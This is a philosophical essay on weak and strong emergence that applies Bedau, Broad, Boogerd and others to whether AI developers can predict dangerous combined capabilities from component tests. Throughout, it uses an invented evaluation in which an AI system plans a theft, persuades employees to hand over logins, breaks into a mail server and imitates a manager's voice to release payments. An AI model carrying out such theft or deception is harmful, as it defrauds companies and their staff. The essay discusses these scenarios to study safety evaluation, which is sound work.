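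The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut to working out its behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is surprising. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that there is no faster way to learn the state of such a system after a million steps than to compute all million. Bedau treats irreducibility and weak emergence as the same thing. Wolfram suggested that many natural systems are irreducible, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

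Proving that a system is irreducible is much harder than suspecting it. Wolfram studied the simplest relatives of the Game of Life, in which black and white cells form a single row and each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for updating the cells. He hypothesised from numerical experiments that most of the rules with complex behaviour are irreducible, but Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of them, rule 110.

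In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition "somewhat loose" because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. They also found that even rule 110 can be run in jumps of 21 steps using a large table of results. Many sequences of cells never occur after the opening steps, and leaving these out shrinks the table to about 3% of its full size. These savings reduce the computation by a fixed factor, but the system still has to be run.

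If some simulations can be shortened and others cannot, it makes sense to treat emergence as a matter of degree. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, calls this the most precise formal definition of amounts of weak emergence he knows. By this measure, deriving the future of the two-by-two block would take roughly zero steps, the glider's a few, and the end of the R pentomino's growth 1,103, unless somebody finds a shorter derivation. Such a measure would be more useful to a developer than a yes-or-no classification. A result that takes an hour to simulate and one that takes a century are both weakly emergent, but the developer can obtain only the first before release.

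### Whether the definition describes the system or the observer

Some philosophers object that "only by simulation" describes the limits of the people studying a system, not the system itself. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, attributes this view to the philosopher Jessica Wilson. She holds it because Bedau allows the whole to be nothing more than its parts in their arrangement, which seems to leave emergence only in what people can know.

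Bedau replies that a derivation can exist even if nobody has found it, just as a large number can be prime even if nobody has tried to factorise it. If someone discovered a shortcut for the R pentomino, this would show that the end of its growth had never been weakly emergent. A being that could calculate at any speed would finish the simulation sooner but would still have to go through the same steps. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* he adds that weak emergence reflects a distinctive kind of complexity in the network of causes, which exists independently of anyone's attempt to explain it.

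Weak emergence can be defined to mean that there is no shortcut to running the system. This answers the objection that the definition is about human minds, but it also makes weak emergence harder to establish, because a few failed attempts to find a shortcut are poor evidence that none exists. Anyone who claims that an AI system's combined behaviour is weakly emergent has to show more than that nobody has yet forecast it without running the system.

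It is also hard to say exactly what counts as simulation. A computer running the R pentomino skips the empty regions of the endless grid, because a short argument shows that they stay empty. The run stops at step 1,103, and another argument shows that the remaining patterns will stay unchanged or oscillate for ever, which no finite run could establish. The derivation is therefore part simulation and part ordinary mathematics. A defender of Bedau can reply that the simulation was still indispensable, since nobody could have known before step 1,103 that the final argument would apply. That seems right for the R pentomino, but working out the glider's future also takes a few steps of simulation followed by an argument, and Bedau does not count that as weakly emergent. The two cases differ in how much simulation they need, which favours Hovda's approach. Bedau accepts that there is a spectrum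 and that any sharp line across it is somewhat arbitrary.

How much simulation is needed also depends on what one counts as a part. Bedau allows that a fact could be weakly emergent relative to one choice of parts and not another, although he says he has encountered this only as an abstract possibility. The choice could matter a great deal for AI. A simple rule might predict a model's success rate at theft from its scores for planning, intrusion and persuasion, even if there is no shortcut for predicting that rate from the billions of numbers inside the model. Evidence that one cannot forecast behaviour from those numbers therefore does not refute the view that capabilities combine by a learnable rule.

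Berenstain argues that Bedau's definition covers too much. The exact arrangement of a patch of random-looking cells may be derivable only by simulation, but it contains nothing that anyone would want to explain. She would therefore also require the state to have a description shorter than a list of every cell. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black, which one can describe by listing the black cells and saying that the rest are white. This requirement is sensible for forecasting, because a feature with a short description is the kind of thing a forecast can be about.

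*Setting the Demons Loose*, an article on computational irreducibility, argues that under the strictest standard of prediction all natural phenomena would trivially count as unpredictable and emergent, so these labels would not distinguish some phenomena from others. Under a looser standard, it argues, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a system is unpredictable. This second claim can be tested by looking for predictable features in irreducible systems.

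### Predicting an outcome without the detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld carried out such a test on Wolfram's 256 rules. They grouped the cells into blocks and gave each block a single value, which threw away some of the detail. They then looked for a new rule that worked on the blocks alone. For every possible starting row, running the original rule and then grouping the cells had to give exactly the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule.

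For example, under rule 146, a white cell turns black if it has exactly one black neighbour, and a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were black. They found that the blocks follow the much simpler rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and the blocks on both sides are black.

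Each step of the new rule covers three steps of the old one. A solid black stretch loses one block from each end at every step of the new rule, so a stretch of ten blocks (30 cells) disappears after five steps, or 15 steps of the old rule. One can predict this without knowing anything about the random-looking activity around the stretch.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a blurred version for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from all four of Wolfram's classes of complexity. They do not know whether the other 16 failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. The result is less impressive for irreducible systems, which matter most here. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the predictable feature they report for it is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so that sequence can appear only in the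 starting row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper has a better example, an automaton by Albert and Culik that has 14 possible states per cell and can imitate every other automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the parts of the rule that Albert and Culik had left open, grouped the cells in pairs, and obtained a version with four states in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity.

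An irreducible system can have predictable features, but Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which less detailed descriptions of it are valid, and a forecaster can only choose among those. A developer who wants to predict how often a system will steal files therefore has no guarantee that this rate is one of the predictable features.

People can also learn how a feature behaves by watching many runs, without deriving it from the parts. In a variant that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, and birth works as in the original game. Every starting pattern soon collapses into a few isolated patterns that stay still or oscillate. Someone who has seen this several times can predict that a new starting pattern will collapse, but must run the game to learn which patterns will remain. Bedau still calls the collapse weakly emergent,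 because the law that predicts it comes from observation rather than derivation.

The original Game of Life has no such typical outcome, and changing one cell can alter what happens to the whole grid. Yet one can measure how often random starting patterns quickly produce a glider, and state the result as a probability. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) similarly reports that simple models of the whole grid predicted its large-scale properties well once fitted to simulation data, but a model built from the behaviour of the cells failed badly.

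A law learned in this way can predict the effect of an intervention. Bedau describes a computer model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures search for food and pass on genes that sometimes mutate. In one version, the mutation rate is itself a gene, and over many generations it tended to fall to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Bedau and his collaborators suggested that rates in this range best balance keeping strategies that work against trying new ones. If so, destroying what the population had learned should raise the rate for a while. In one run they scrambled every creature's behavioural genes at step 333,333. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered. The hypothesis correctly predicted the direction of the change, although nobody could have derived what happened from the individual creatures without a simulation.

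An outcome can therefore be predictable even when its details are not. Bedau's example is a transport strike that puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office is late. The exact traffic jam depends on thousands of separate journeys, but the lateness depends only on whether traffic density is above a critical level. If the staged theft is like this, the developer can forecast its success rate from earlier runs. If it is like the original Game of Life, where a small change in the starting state can alter the outcome, a good forecast for one company may be badly wrong for the next. The theft could meet the definition of weak emergence in either case, so the developer has to check how stable the rate is from one run, company and system to another.

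### What it means to simulate an AI system

A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Working through that arithmetic step by step is running the model. The developer knows this arithmetic exactly, as a player of the Game of Life knows its rules. But the staged theft also depends on the employees, the server and any random choices in how the model picks words. In Bedau's terms these are external conditions, and the developer controls some and can only guess at others.

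The most direct option is to run the system on the whole task. Unlike any composition rule, this includes every interaction among its capabilities, even those nobody has thought to list. But each run gives the result for only one set of external conditions. In the invented case, 9 thefts in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16 in 100, and that estimate applies only to companies like the mock one. An action that the system takes once in 10,000 trials has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100. A run may also be too short to show what happens later. Somebody who stopped the R pentomino after 1,000 steps would still not know whether it grows for ever, and a week of watching an AI system may leave a similar doubt about a year of use. Running the full system may also be dangerous.

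A smaller system is cheaper and usually safer to run, but running it does not simulate the larger one in Bedau's sense, because its numbers are different and it therefore follows a different rule. Variants of the Game of Life show how much a small change of rule can matter. If cells survive only with three neighbours, instead of two or three, the game quickly collapses instead of producing its usual variety.

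Smaller systems can instead provide evidence for a law. The developer measures the theft rate at several sizes, finds a trend and extends it to the larger system. This works only if the trend continues, and researchers disagree about how often new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. A small system also cannot reveal an interaction that requires an ability it lacks. If it never persuades anybody to give up a login, its runs cannot show how much persuasion would help with intrusion.

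The developer can also run a restricted copy, which uses the same model as the full system but has fewer tools, less time or no internet connection. Because the model is the same, the full system can do anything harmful that the copy does. If the copy does nothing harmful, the developer learns much less. The Game of Life has patterns called glider guns, which send out gliders at regular intervals, and others called eaters, which destroy any glider that hits them. A gun aimed at an eater never grows beyond a certain size. Without the eater, the gun fills the grid with an endless stream of gliders. A restriction on an AI system may suppress behaviour in the same way, and a run with the restriction in place would not show how much it was suppressing.

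The developer can investigate this by lifting the restrictions on tools and permissions one at a time, then in pairs, and watching for a change. This method has the same weakness as testing small groups of capabilities, in that it will miss a danger that appears only when the developer lifts three or more restrictions together.

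## The view that the behaviour of the whole cannot be deduced from its parts

A weakly emergent fact follows from complete knowledge of the parts, even if simulation is the only way to derive it. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that certain wholes have properties that do not follow from their parts at all. If combined AI capabilities were like that, a developer who knew everything about planning, intrusion and persuasion separately, and had a computer of unlimited speed, still could not forecast the staged theft.

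The classic version of this claim comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad, in "Mechanism and Its Alternatives", a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925).

### Broad and common salt

Broad considers a whole, which he writes R(A, B, C), whose parts A, B and C stand in a relation R to one another. All wholes of this form share certain characteristic properties. The whole is emergent in Broad's sense if nobody could deduce these properties "even in theory" from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes where they stand in other relations.

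His example is common salt, a compound of sodium and chlorine. A chemist can study sodium alone, chlorine alone, sodium in sodium sulphate and chlorine in silver chloride. So far as anyone knew in 1925, none of this would let the chemist deduce how salt behaves.

Broad thought that the parts of such a compound and their arrangement completely determine its properties. Silver and chlorine, joined in the right way, always give a substance with the properties of silver chloride. But the law that connects them is, as far as he could tell, a law about silver chloride alone. It is not a special case of a general law for all compounds, and one cannot derive it by combining a law about silver compounds with a law about chlorine compounds. A chemist has to examine a sample to discover the law, and can then predict the behaviour of every later sample. An emergent property in Broad's sense is therefore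 unpredictable only the first time, but a developer facing a first critical try would still be unable to predict it.

Broad contrasts this with a clock. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict exactly how it will behave from a description of its construction and knowledge of springs and rigid bodies learned from other objects. The clock is therefore not emergent by his standard, even though no spring or wheel can tell the time alone.

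Even for the clock, though, knowing how each part behaves separately is not enough. One also needs a law for combining their behaviour, and people learn such laws by examining other wholes. Broad illustrates this with two taps that fill a tank, each at a known rate when it runs alone. It does not follow logically that both together will deliver the sum. If they draw on the same pipe, each may deliver less while the other is open, so the parts themselves behave differently when combined. If one runs hot and the other cold, each delivers what it did before, but their contributions do not simply add, because the water changes volume when it mixes.

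### Two places where a deduction can fail

Eighty years later, the cell biologists and philosophers Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature* that Broad's definition treats two conditions as one. To deduce the behaviour of the whole from its separate parts, they explain, one must first work out how the parts will behave inside the whole, and then work out from this what the whole will do.

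- The *vertical condition* holds if nobody can explain the whole even from how its parts behave inside it.
- The *horizontal condition* holds if nobody can deduce how the parts behave inside the whole from how they behave alone or in other combinations.

Either condition is enough for emergence in Broad's sense, but the vertical one is far more radical. If it holds, even someone who had observed every part inside the whole could not explain what the whole does. Boogerd and colleagues find nothing like this in living cells. The horizontal condition allows a complete mechanical explanation, as long as the explanation can use observations of the parts inside the whole.

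The horizontal condition depends on which "other combinations" a person may study, and Broad was not consistent about this. Boogerd and colleagues argue that if one may study the parts only in isolation, almost everything is emergent, because even the weight of a pile of sand cannot be deduced from the weights of its grains without knowing that weights add. If one may also study larger wholes that contain the whole in question, nothing is emergent, because an explanation of the larger whole already covers the smaller. Allowing wholes of equal complexity creates a similar problem, since some are nearly identical to the one under study. Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow only simpler wholes.

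They also say that an experimenter may not place a part in conditions copied from the full system and call the result a simpler whole, because the experimenter had to look at the full system to know which conditions to copy. The extra intrusion test in the invented theft, which starts the system with an employee's login, is a borderline case. It breaks this rule if the evaluator got the idea from watching a full theft, but not if the idea came from thinking about how offices work.

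### Two stable halves that make an unstable whole

The biochemical case that Boogerd and colleagues use is a chain of three reactions inside a cell. Enzyme 1 turns substance X₀ into X₁, enzyme 2 turns X₁ into X₂, and enzyme 3 turns X₂ into X₃. The surroundings keep X₀ and X₃ constant, while the amounts of X₁ and X₂ can vary. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the rates of the three reactions, then

rate of change of X₁ = v₁ − v₂

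rate of change of X₂ = v₂ − v₃.

The chain is in a steady state when both of these are zero. It is stable if a small disturbance to X₁ or X₂ dies away.

Boogerd and colleagues split the chain into two halves. In one they hold X₂ fixed and let X₁ vary, and in the other they do the reverse. They assume that each half is stable, so that any small excess of X₁ or X₂ corrects itself, and show that the complete chain can still be unstable. When both substances vary, a change in X₁ alters X₂, which in turn alters X₁. The chain is unstable if these effects between the halves outweigh the self-correction within them.

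Some invented figures show how this happens. Let x be the excess of X₁ over its steady amount and y the excess of X₂, and suppose that

rate of change of x = −x + 4y

rate of change of y = x − y.

Each half is stable alone, because x shrinks at a rate equal to its own size when y is held at zero, and y does the same when x is held at zero. When both vary, starting from x = 2 and y = 1, the rate of change of x is −2 + 4 = 2 and that of y is 2 − 1 = 1. Each now grows at a rate equal to its own size, so the disturbance keeps getting larger. The whole is unstable because the product of the two effects between the halves, 4 × 1 = 4, is greater than the product of the two self-corrections, 1 × 1 = 1. If the effect of y on x were 0.25 instead of 4, the same two halves would form a stable whole.

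In the cell, a large effect of this kind can arise if X₂ speeds up enzyme 1. More X₂ then leads to more X₁, which leads to more X₂. Boogerd and colleagues note that two stable halves can make an unstable whole only if each affects the other. They also explain that the same chain can be stable in one environment and unstable in another because an enzyme's sensitivity to a substance depends on how much of that substance, and of others, is already present.

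Every step here has an ordinary mechanism, so the vertical condition fails. Boogerd and colleagues still call the instability strongly emergent, because they think it meets the horizontal condition. A biologist who studied each half separately would find only stability. They reject the label "weak emergence", which they take to cover any property that belongs to a physical system as a whole and depends on how its parts are arranged. They object that this definition, which is much broader than Bedau's, makes every organisational property emergent.

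Their claim that nobody could predict the instability "even in principle" goes too far. The effect of X₂ on enzyme 1 is a property of enzyme 1. A biochemist could put that enzyme in a test tube, vary the amount of X₂, and record how the rate changes. After doing the same for the other enzymes, the biochemist could calculate the instability without assembling the chain. Boogerd and colleagues describe this method earlier in their paper. They object that studying a part under realistic conditions requires knowing the concentrations in the full system, but if the rate equations are complete, solving them gives those concentrations too. Inferring that the whole is stable because each half is stable is a real mistake and an easy one to make, but it comes from recording too little about the parts.

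### All or nothing

Such a failure can be complete, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a company's payment software releases money only if someone enters a correctly formatted order, the order comes from a manager's account, and a phone call in the manager's voice confirms it while the account is still logged in. An AI system needs capability A to prepare the order, B to get into the account and C to imitate the voice. The developer can switch each capability on or off, and records how often money leaves the company.

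A second AI system has the same three capabilities, but a quirk of its tools logs it out of any account as soon as it makes a phone call, so it can never complete a payment.

| Capabilities switched on | Payments in 100 trials, first system | Payments in 100 trials, second system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 0 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 0 |

The first three rows cover seven combinations, and the two systems have identical results on all of them, so no rule based only on those results can distinguish the systems. In the expansion by order, the first system has no interaction below the third order. If a harm required ten capabilities, a developer could likewise test all 1,023 smaller combinations and find zero every time.

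The example meets the horizontal condition relative to these test results. It doesn't meet the vertical condition, because anybody who has read the payment rules can explain the theft in a sentence. It also isn't strong emergence, which would be impossible to deduce even with complete knowledge of the parts. Somebody who examined the payment software and each system's tools could work out which system was dangerous before running either. A result can therefore be impossible to foresee from smaller tests and still be deducible from the parts.

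The example also depends on the developer recording very little. When the second system has B and C switched on, it gets into the account, makes the call and is logged out. No money moves, and none would have moved anyway without a correct order, but a developer who read the activity log would see a difference between the two systems. Tests of smaller combinations may look uninformative only because the developer counts completed harms and ignores how far each attempt went.

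A measured success rate of zero may also be a small rate that the test missed. Suppose that each of the three checks lets an attempt through 9 times in 10 if the system has the relevant capability and once in 100 if it does not. With two capabilities, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081, and a test of 100 trials would show no payments about 44% of the time. With all three, the rate is 0.9³ = 0.729. The product rule could predict that figure from the rates with no capabilities and with one, but those rates are 1 in a million and 9 in 100,000, and measuring them would take millions of trials. If the smaller combinations never succeed, more trials of the same kind will not help predict the rate with all three.

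### Surroundings that nobody has tried

All-or-nothing cases are extreme. Broad had already given a more ordinary reason to distrust tests of separate parts in an earlier paper, *Mechanical explanation and its alternatives* (1919), which Boogerd and colleagues quote at length. He writes the chemical behaviour of a compound A as a function of three things:

f(its atoms, their structure, its surroundings).

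Chemists had found that A's behaviour stays the same or changes in familiar ways over a wide range of surroundings, but they had never shown this for all possible surroundings. If A joins B and C in a living body, its surroundings include B, C and the structure of the whole body, and these may be very different from anything chemists have tried. Broad concludes that it would not be surprising if A then showed new properties.

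Broad's point applies to the staged theft. The system persuaded 25 employees in 100 to give up a login when it knew nothing about them. If it breaks into the mail server, it can read their private messages before it writes to them. The break-in changes the conditions under which the system tries to persuade them, and the score of 25 was not measured under those conditions.

This argument is weaker than the one Broad made in 1925, so it is harder to dispute. The function f is the same throughout, so A obeys no new law inside the living body. The chemists have sampled only part of the function, and someone who knew all of it could predict what A would do. The argument also gives no reason to expect a change in any particular case. How far to trust the tests depends on how varied the earlier surroundings were and how different the new ones are. Broad thought it "not particularly rash" to extend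 the laws of motion to unfamiliar objects, because people had checked them on wholes of very different sizes and structures.

### Chalmers and the case of consciousness

In recent philosophy, strong emergence usually means something closer to the vertical condition. Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks the only clear case is consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a person.

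Chalmers mentions two arguments that facts about conscious experience cannot be deduced from physical facts. The first is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that one can coherently imagine a world physically identical to this one but without consciousness. If the deduction is impossible, Chalmers argues, nature must contain further basic laws that connect physical facts to experience. Under those laws, an exact copy of a brain state would still come with exactly the same experience.

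Broad had said much the same about the smell of ammonia. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see the structure of atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry works mechanically, Broad argued, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine, in what proportions, and that the gas they form dissolves in water. The archangel could even deduce what the gas does to the lining of the nose, but not what it smells like. The conclusion remains controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, strong emergence is inconsistent with physicalism, the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena constitute and completely determine all natural phenomena.

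Chalmers denies that chemistry and biology are strongly emergent, except where they may depend on consciousness. He argues that a being who knew where every atom is at every time could work out where all the molecules are, and from there the facts about cells, animals and economies. This would be true even if nobody could derive the laws of chemistry from the laws of physics, because the being would start from the physical facts as well as the laws.

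That starting point includes everything the atoms will do in future, whereas a forecaster has only the laws and a starting state. Chalmers recognises this difference and describes an intermediate kind of emergence, in which high-level facts do not follow from low-level laws and starting conditions. It would require principles by which certain large-scale arrangements have effects that the low-level laws leave out. He considers this coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it, and suggests that if it exists anywhere, it is most likely in quantum measurement, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. For anybody trying to predict behaviour, this intermediate kind would be a bigger problem than the puzzle about consciousness.

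### Why a computer program is a poor candidate

A program running on known hardware is about as far from strong emergence as anything can be. Engineers design each circuit to give the same output for the same input, so a circuit that multiplies two numbers gives the same product whether the model is writing a poem or a fraudulent email. The circuits therefore behave the same way inside the whole as they do on a test bench, and the horizontal condition fails. The vertical condition also fails, because the model's output is the result of the calculation that the circuits carry out. Given the numbers in the model, the input and the result of each random choice, a person with enough paper and time could work out every word in advance.

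In his 1990 note, Chalmers remarks that it feels unsatisfactory to call the computations of a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, emergent relative to the circuits. A neural network feels more emergent to him. He explains that a programmer put all the complexity into the COBOL program, whereas a network produces complex behaviour from simple units combined in simple ways. The contrast is about how much complexity comes out relative to what was put in, not whether anyone could deduce the behaviour.

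This description simplifies real computers. A chip can have a fault, the order in which it adds numbers can change the rounding, and users and websites respond in ways the developer does not control. These are all further physical conditions, and none is a reason to suspect a new law that takes effect only in large programs. If an AI system were conscious, Chalmers's argument might apply to its experience. But he treats emergent qualities and emergent behaviour as separate possibilities, and the system's behaviour would still follow from the arithmetic.

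None of this shows that component tests are enough to predict a combined result, because a planning score is not a part of the model the way a multiplying circuit is.

### Emergence relative to a theory

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel raised a general objection to Broad's view in 1961, in a passage that Boogerd and colleagues quote. He argued that a property may be emergent relative to one theory and not to another. To call a property emergent is to say that certain statements do not follow logically from certain others, which is a fact about the statements rather than a special feature of the object. Hempel and Oppenheim took a similar position in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* in 1948. On this view, anyone who calls salt emergent has to specify which theory of sodium and chlorine they mean.

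The history of chemistry seems to support the objection. Boogerd and colleagues note that quantum theory is widely believed to be able to explain both chemical bonds and the properties of compounds. If so, somebody with that theory could in principle deduce the behaviour of salt, which Broad's contemporaries could not. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that such explanations ended British emergentism, the school of thought to which Broad belonged. On his account, the emergentists had made no philosophical mistake, but quantum mechanics undermined their chemical examples.

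Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this account of the decline and question whether the doctrine was inconsistent with quantum mechanics. Whatever ended the movement, a better theory could always have defeated Broad's argument from salt. Broad knew this, and wrote that apparently emergent laws in the physical world might be due to ignorance of microscopic structure or to mathematical incompetence.

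The question also remains open in chemistry. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (Scerri, 2024) describes a long-standing problem about isomers, which are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements, such as Broad's examples of acetone and propionaldehyde. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy comes from a mathematical object called the Hamiltonian. Two isomers have the same Hamiltonian, so the theory does not strictly yield the structure that distinguishes them. This is a real gap in the derivation, but not quite the one Broad needed, because his definition assumes the chemist already knows how the atoms are arranged and concerns whether the compound's properties can then be deduced.

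Boogerd and colleagues reply to Nagel that their kind of emergence does not depend on ignorance, because they allow complete knowledge of all causal factors and theories. They exclude evidence from equally or more complex systems only because including it would make the question trivial. This answers the charge that they have mistaken ignorance for a feature of the world. But emergence in their sense is still relative in another way, because whether the instability counts as emergent depends on which observations one allows as a starting point. An evaluator can accept this, because a claim that an AI system's behaviour is not deducible is definite and checkable only if it specifies those observations, as in "not deducible from these seven tests".

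### The collapse problem

Another objection starts from Broad's phrase "the most complete knowledge" of the parts. One property of sodium is that it forms a compound that dissolves in water when it combines with chlorine in the right way. If complete knowledge of sodium includes this property, anyone with that knowledge can deduce that salt dissolves in water. The same argument applies to any supposed emergent property, so nothing is strongly emergent. The philosopher Elanor Taylor calls this the collapse problem. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence’s Collapse Problem*, reviews the debate and traces an early form of it to a criticism by Kurt Grelling that Hempel and Oppenheim discussed.

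Defenders of strong emergence have tried to exclude such properties from the list. Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson suggest that saying sodium can form something soluble means only that sodium is a precondition for the compound, which alone has the real power to dissolve. Taylor answers that it is the same power, however it manifests. Baysan and Wilson also propose calling a power new if it does not depend entirely on a specified set of fundamental forces. Taylor suspects that every such restriction is tailored to protect favoured examples and lets others collapse. Fritzman expects neither side to win this part of the debate.

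Fritzman himself replies that the collapse problem treats the relation between the parts as fixed. Sodium can relate to other things in an enormous number of ways, and complete knowledge of it would include what happens in each. He argues that gathering this knowledge would plausibly take more information than the universe contains and more time than the universe has existed, so the deduction is physically impossible. He concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

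This keeps the term but changes its meaning. Broad introduced his archangel to exclude deductions that are merely too long for anyone to carry out. If strong emergence includes these cases, it no longer requires that the behaviour of the whole be impossible in principle to deduce from its parts.

Broad anticipated the collapse problem. He said we may credit each element with innumerable "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of some other element, or we may say that the elements have no such properties and that no general law of composition exists. He thought the choice mattered little, because either way nobody could predict how an unexamined compound would behave.

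That response seems right for practical purposes. In the payment example, one can add to the description of capability A that it leads to a theft when B and C are also present, and the theft then follows directly from A's properties. But if the developer can discover this property only by running all three capabilities together, listing it gives no earlier warning. The collapse problem is a good argument against the idea that the whole contains something its parts could not account for, but it gives no reason to think that component tests will find the relevant properties.

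### What the halting problem does and does not show

The most recent argument for strong emergence comes from computer science. In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025) start from Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. They assume that the universe is, or runs on, a computer that can take only a finite number of steps. They then look for a question with an objective answer that nobody in such a universe could derive step by step, but that somebody could discover and check. The answer must also be able to affect what happens next.

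Murialdo and colleagues argue that questions about whether certain programs stop would fit, because of a result published in 2021 by Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues. *MIP\* = RE* describes how a person with little computing power can check an answer to such a question by questioning several powerful but untrusted respondents. Murialdo and colleagues compare the method to a blind woman testing a man's claim that her two marbles differ in colour. She either swaps them behind her back or doesn't, then asks him which is which. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than 1 in a million, so she can test his claim without seeing the colours.

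A robot could be programmed to move one way if an answer passes the check and another way if it fails. Its movement would then depend on a fact that the universe did not have the capacity to derive. Murialdo and colleagues take this to suggest strong emergence, but they do not claim to have proved that it exists. The argument requires that somebody inside the universe could come upon the answer, and they claim only that this is plausible.

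Turing's theorem is too weak to support the argument. As with patterns in the Game of Life, it leaves open whether one can find out if a particular program will stop. It also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it follows fixed rules and ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle for ever. Running it for at most 2ⁿ steps, or 8 steps for a machine with 3 bits, therefore shows whether it will stop, because if it has not stopped by then, it never will.

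Analysing a machine with 1,000 bits could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, which no computer will ever carry out. Murialdo and colleagues need only a machine too large for any computer in the universe to analyse. Some finite machine will be too large for any given computer, but a larger computer could analyse it, and that is all that "deducible in principle" requires. They concede that their version of strong emergence may cover only states that follow logically from earlier ones, which are not strongly emergent in Broad's sense or Chalmers's.

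The robot does not change this. If the robot got the answer from inside a closed universe, the answer arrived through some chain of ordinary steps or random events. Somebody who followed that chain could predict the robot's movement without deriving the answer.

The same distinction applies to an AI system with a limit on output length. Every run of such a model stops, so the developer can find out what it does with a given input by running it. The developer may also want to know whether any input would lead it to write, say, a working exploit. If inputs are 1,000 symbols long and each symbol is one of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Turing's theorem does not rule out checking them all, but there are far too many to check in practice.

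## How many parts must be tested together: evidence from genetics, drug combinations and software

Testing small combinations is enough only if interactions among many parts are rare or small. The payment example had a large interaction among three capabilities, since money moved only when the system had all of them. Researchers in genetics, medicine and software engineering have measured how common such interactions are in real systems.

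### Single and paired changes in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends on which of 20 kinds is at each site. Geneticists call interactions between changes at different sites *epistasis*. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 experiments that each changed 3 to 16 sites in a protein. Each experiment measured at least 40% of the possible combinations, which numbered 160,000 in the largest experiment.

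Their model gives every amino acid an average effect and every pair an interaction, and adds these up to a score s. It then converts the score into the measured function:

function = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s)).

L and U are the lowest and highest values that the experiment can register. The curve is flat near both limits, because one more harmful change makes no visible difference to a protein that has already stopped working. Suppose L is 0, U is 1, the score starts at −6, and each of three changes adds 3. The measured value rises from 0.002 to 0.05, 0.50 and then 0.95. The changes seem to reinforce one another strongly on the measured scale, even though their effects on the score only add.

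For 16 of the 20 datasets, Park and colleagues checked the model on combinations they had left out when fitting it. For the other four, they used repeat measurements. The table gives the median share of variation in function that the model explained.

| Effects in the model | Without the limits L and U | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes only | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Single changes and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
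| Single changes, pairs and groups of three | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Once the model allowed for the limits, single changes and pairs explained at least 92% of the variation in every dataset. The model's predictions were off by more than a fifth of the measured range for at most 2% of the combinations in any dataset.

This is excellent evidence that a short rule exists, but much weaker evidence that testing small combinations could reveal it. The model had learned from combinations of every size, including proteins with most of the studied sites changed. In a test closer to what a cautious developer would do, Park and colleagues used variants of one reference protein with at most one, two or three changes to predict the variants with more. The median share of variation explained was below 0.2 in all three cases.

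Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) object in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* that this comparison uses a poor method, which computes each interaction from a few measurements and so magnifies their errors. They show that when each site has two options, an ordinary regression centred on a reference protein gives exactly the same predictions as the model of Park and colleagues. They are right about the regression, but it works by averaging each effect over many combinations. If someone has measured only single changes and pairs, and fits a model with single effects and pairs, there is nothing to average over, and the regression reduces to the method that failed in the comparison.

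Dupic and colleagues also dispute that a high share of explained variation makes interactions unimportant, and the payment example supports them. Across all eight combinations, single effects and pairs account for 86% of the variation in payments. A model fitted with only these effects gives 87.5 payments in 100 trials for the full set, close to the true 100, but only because the full set was among the results used to fit it. A developer who had tested just the seven smaller combinations would have forecast zero.

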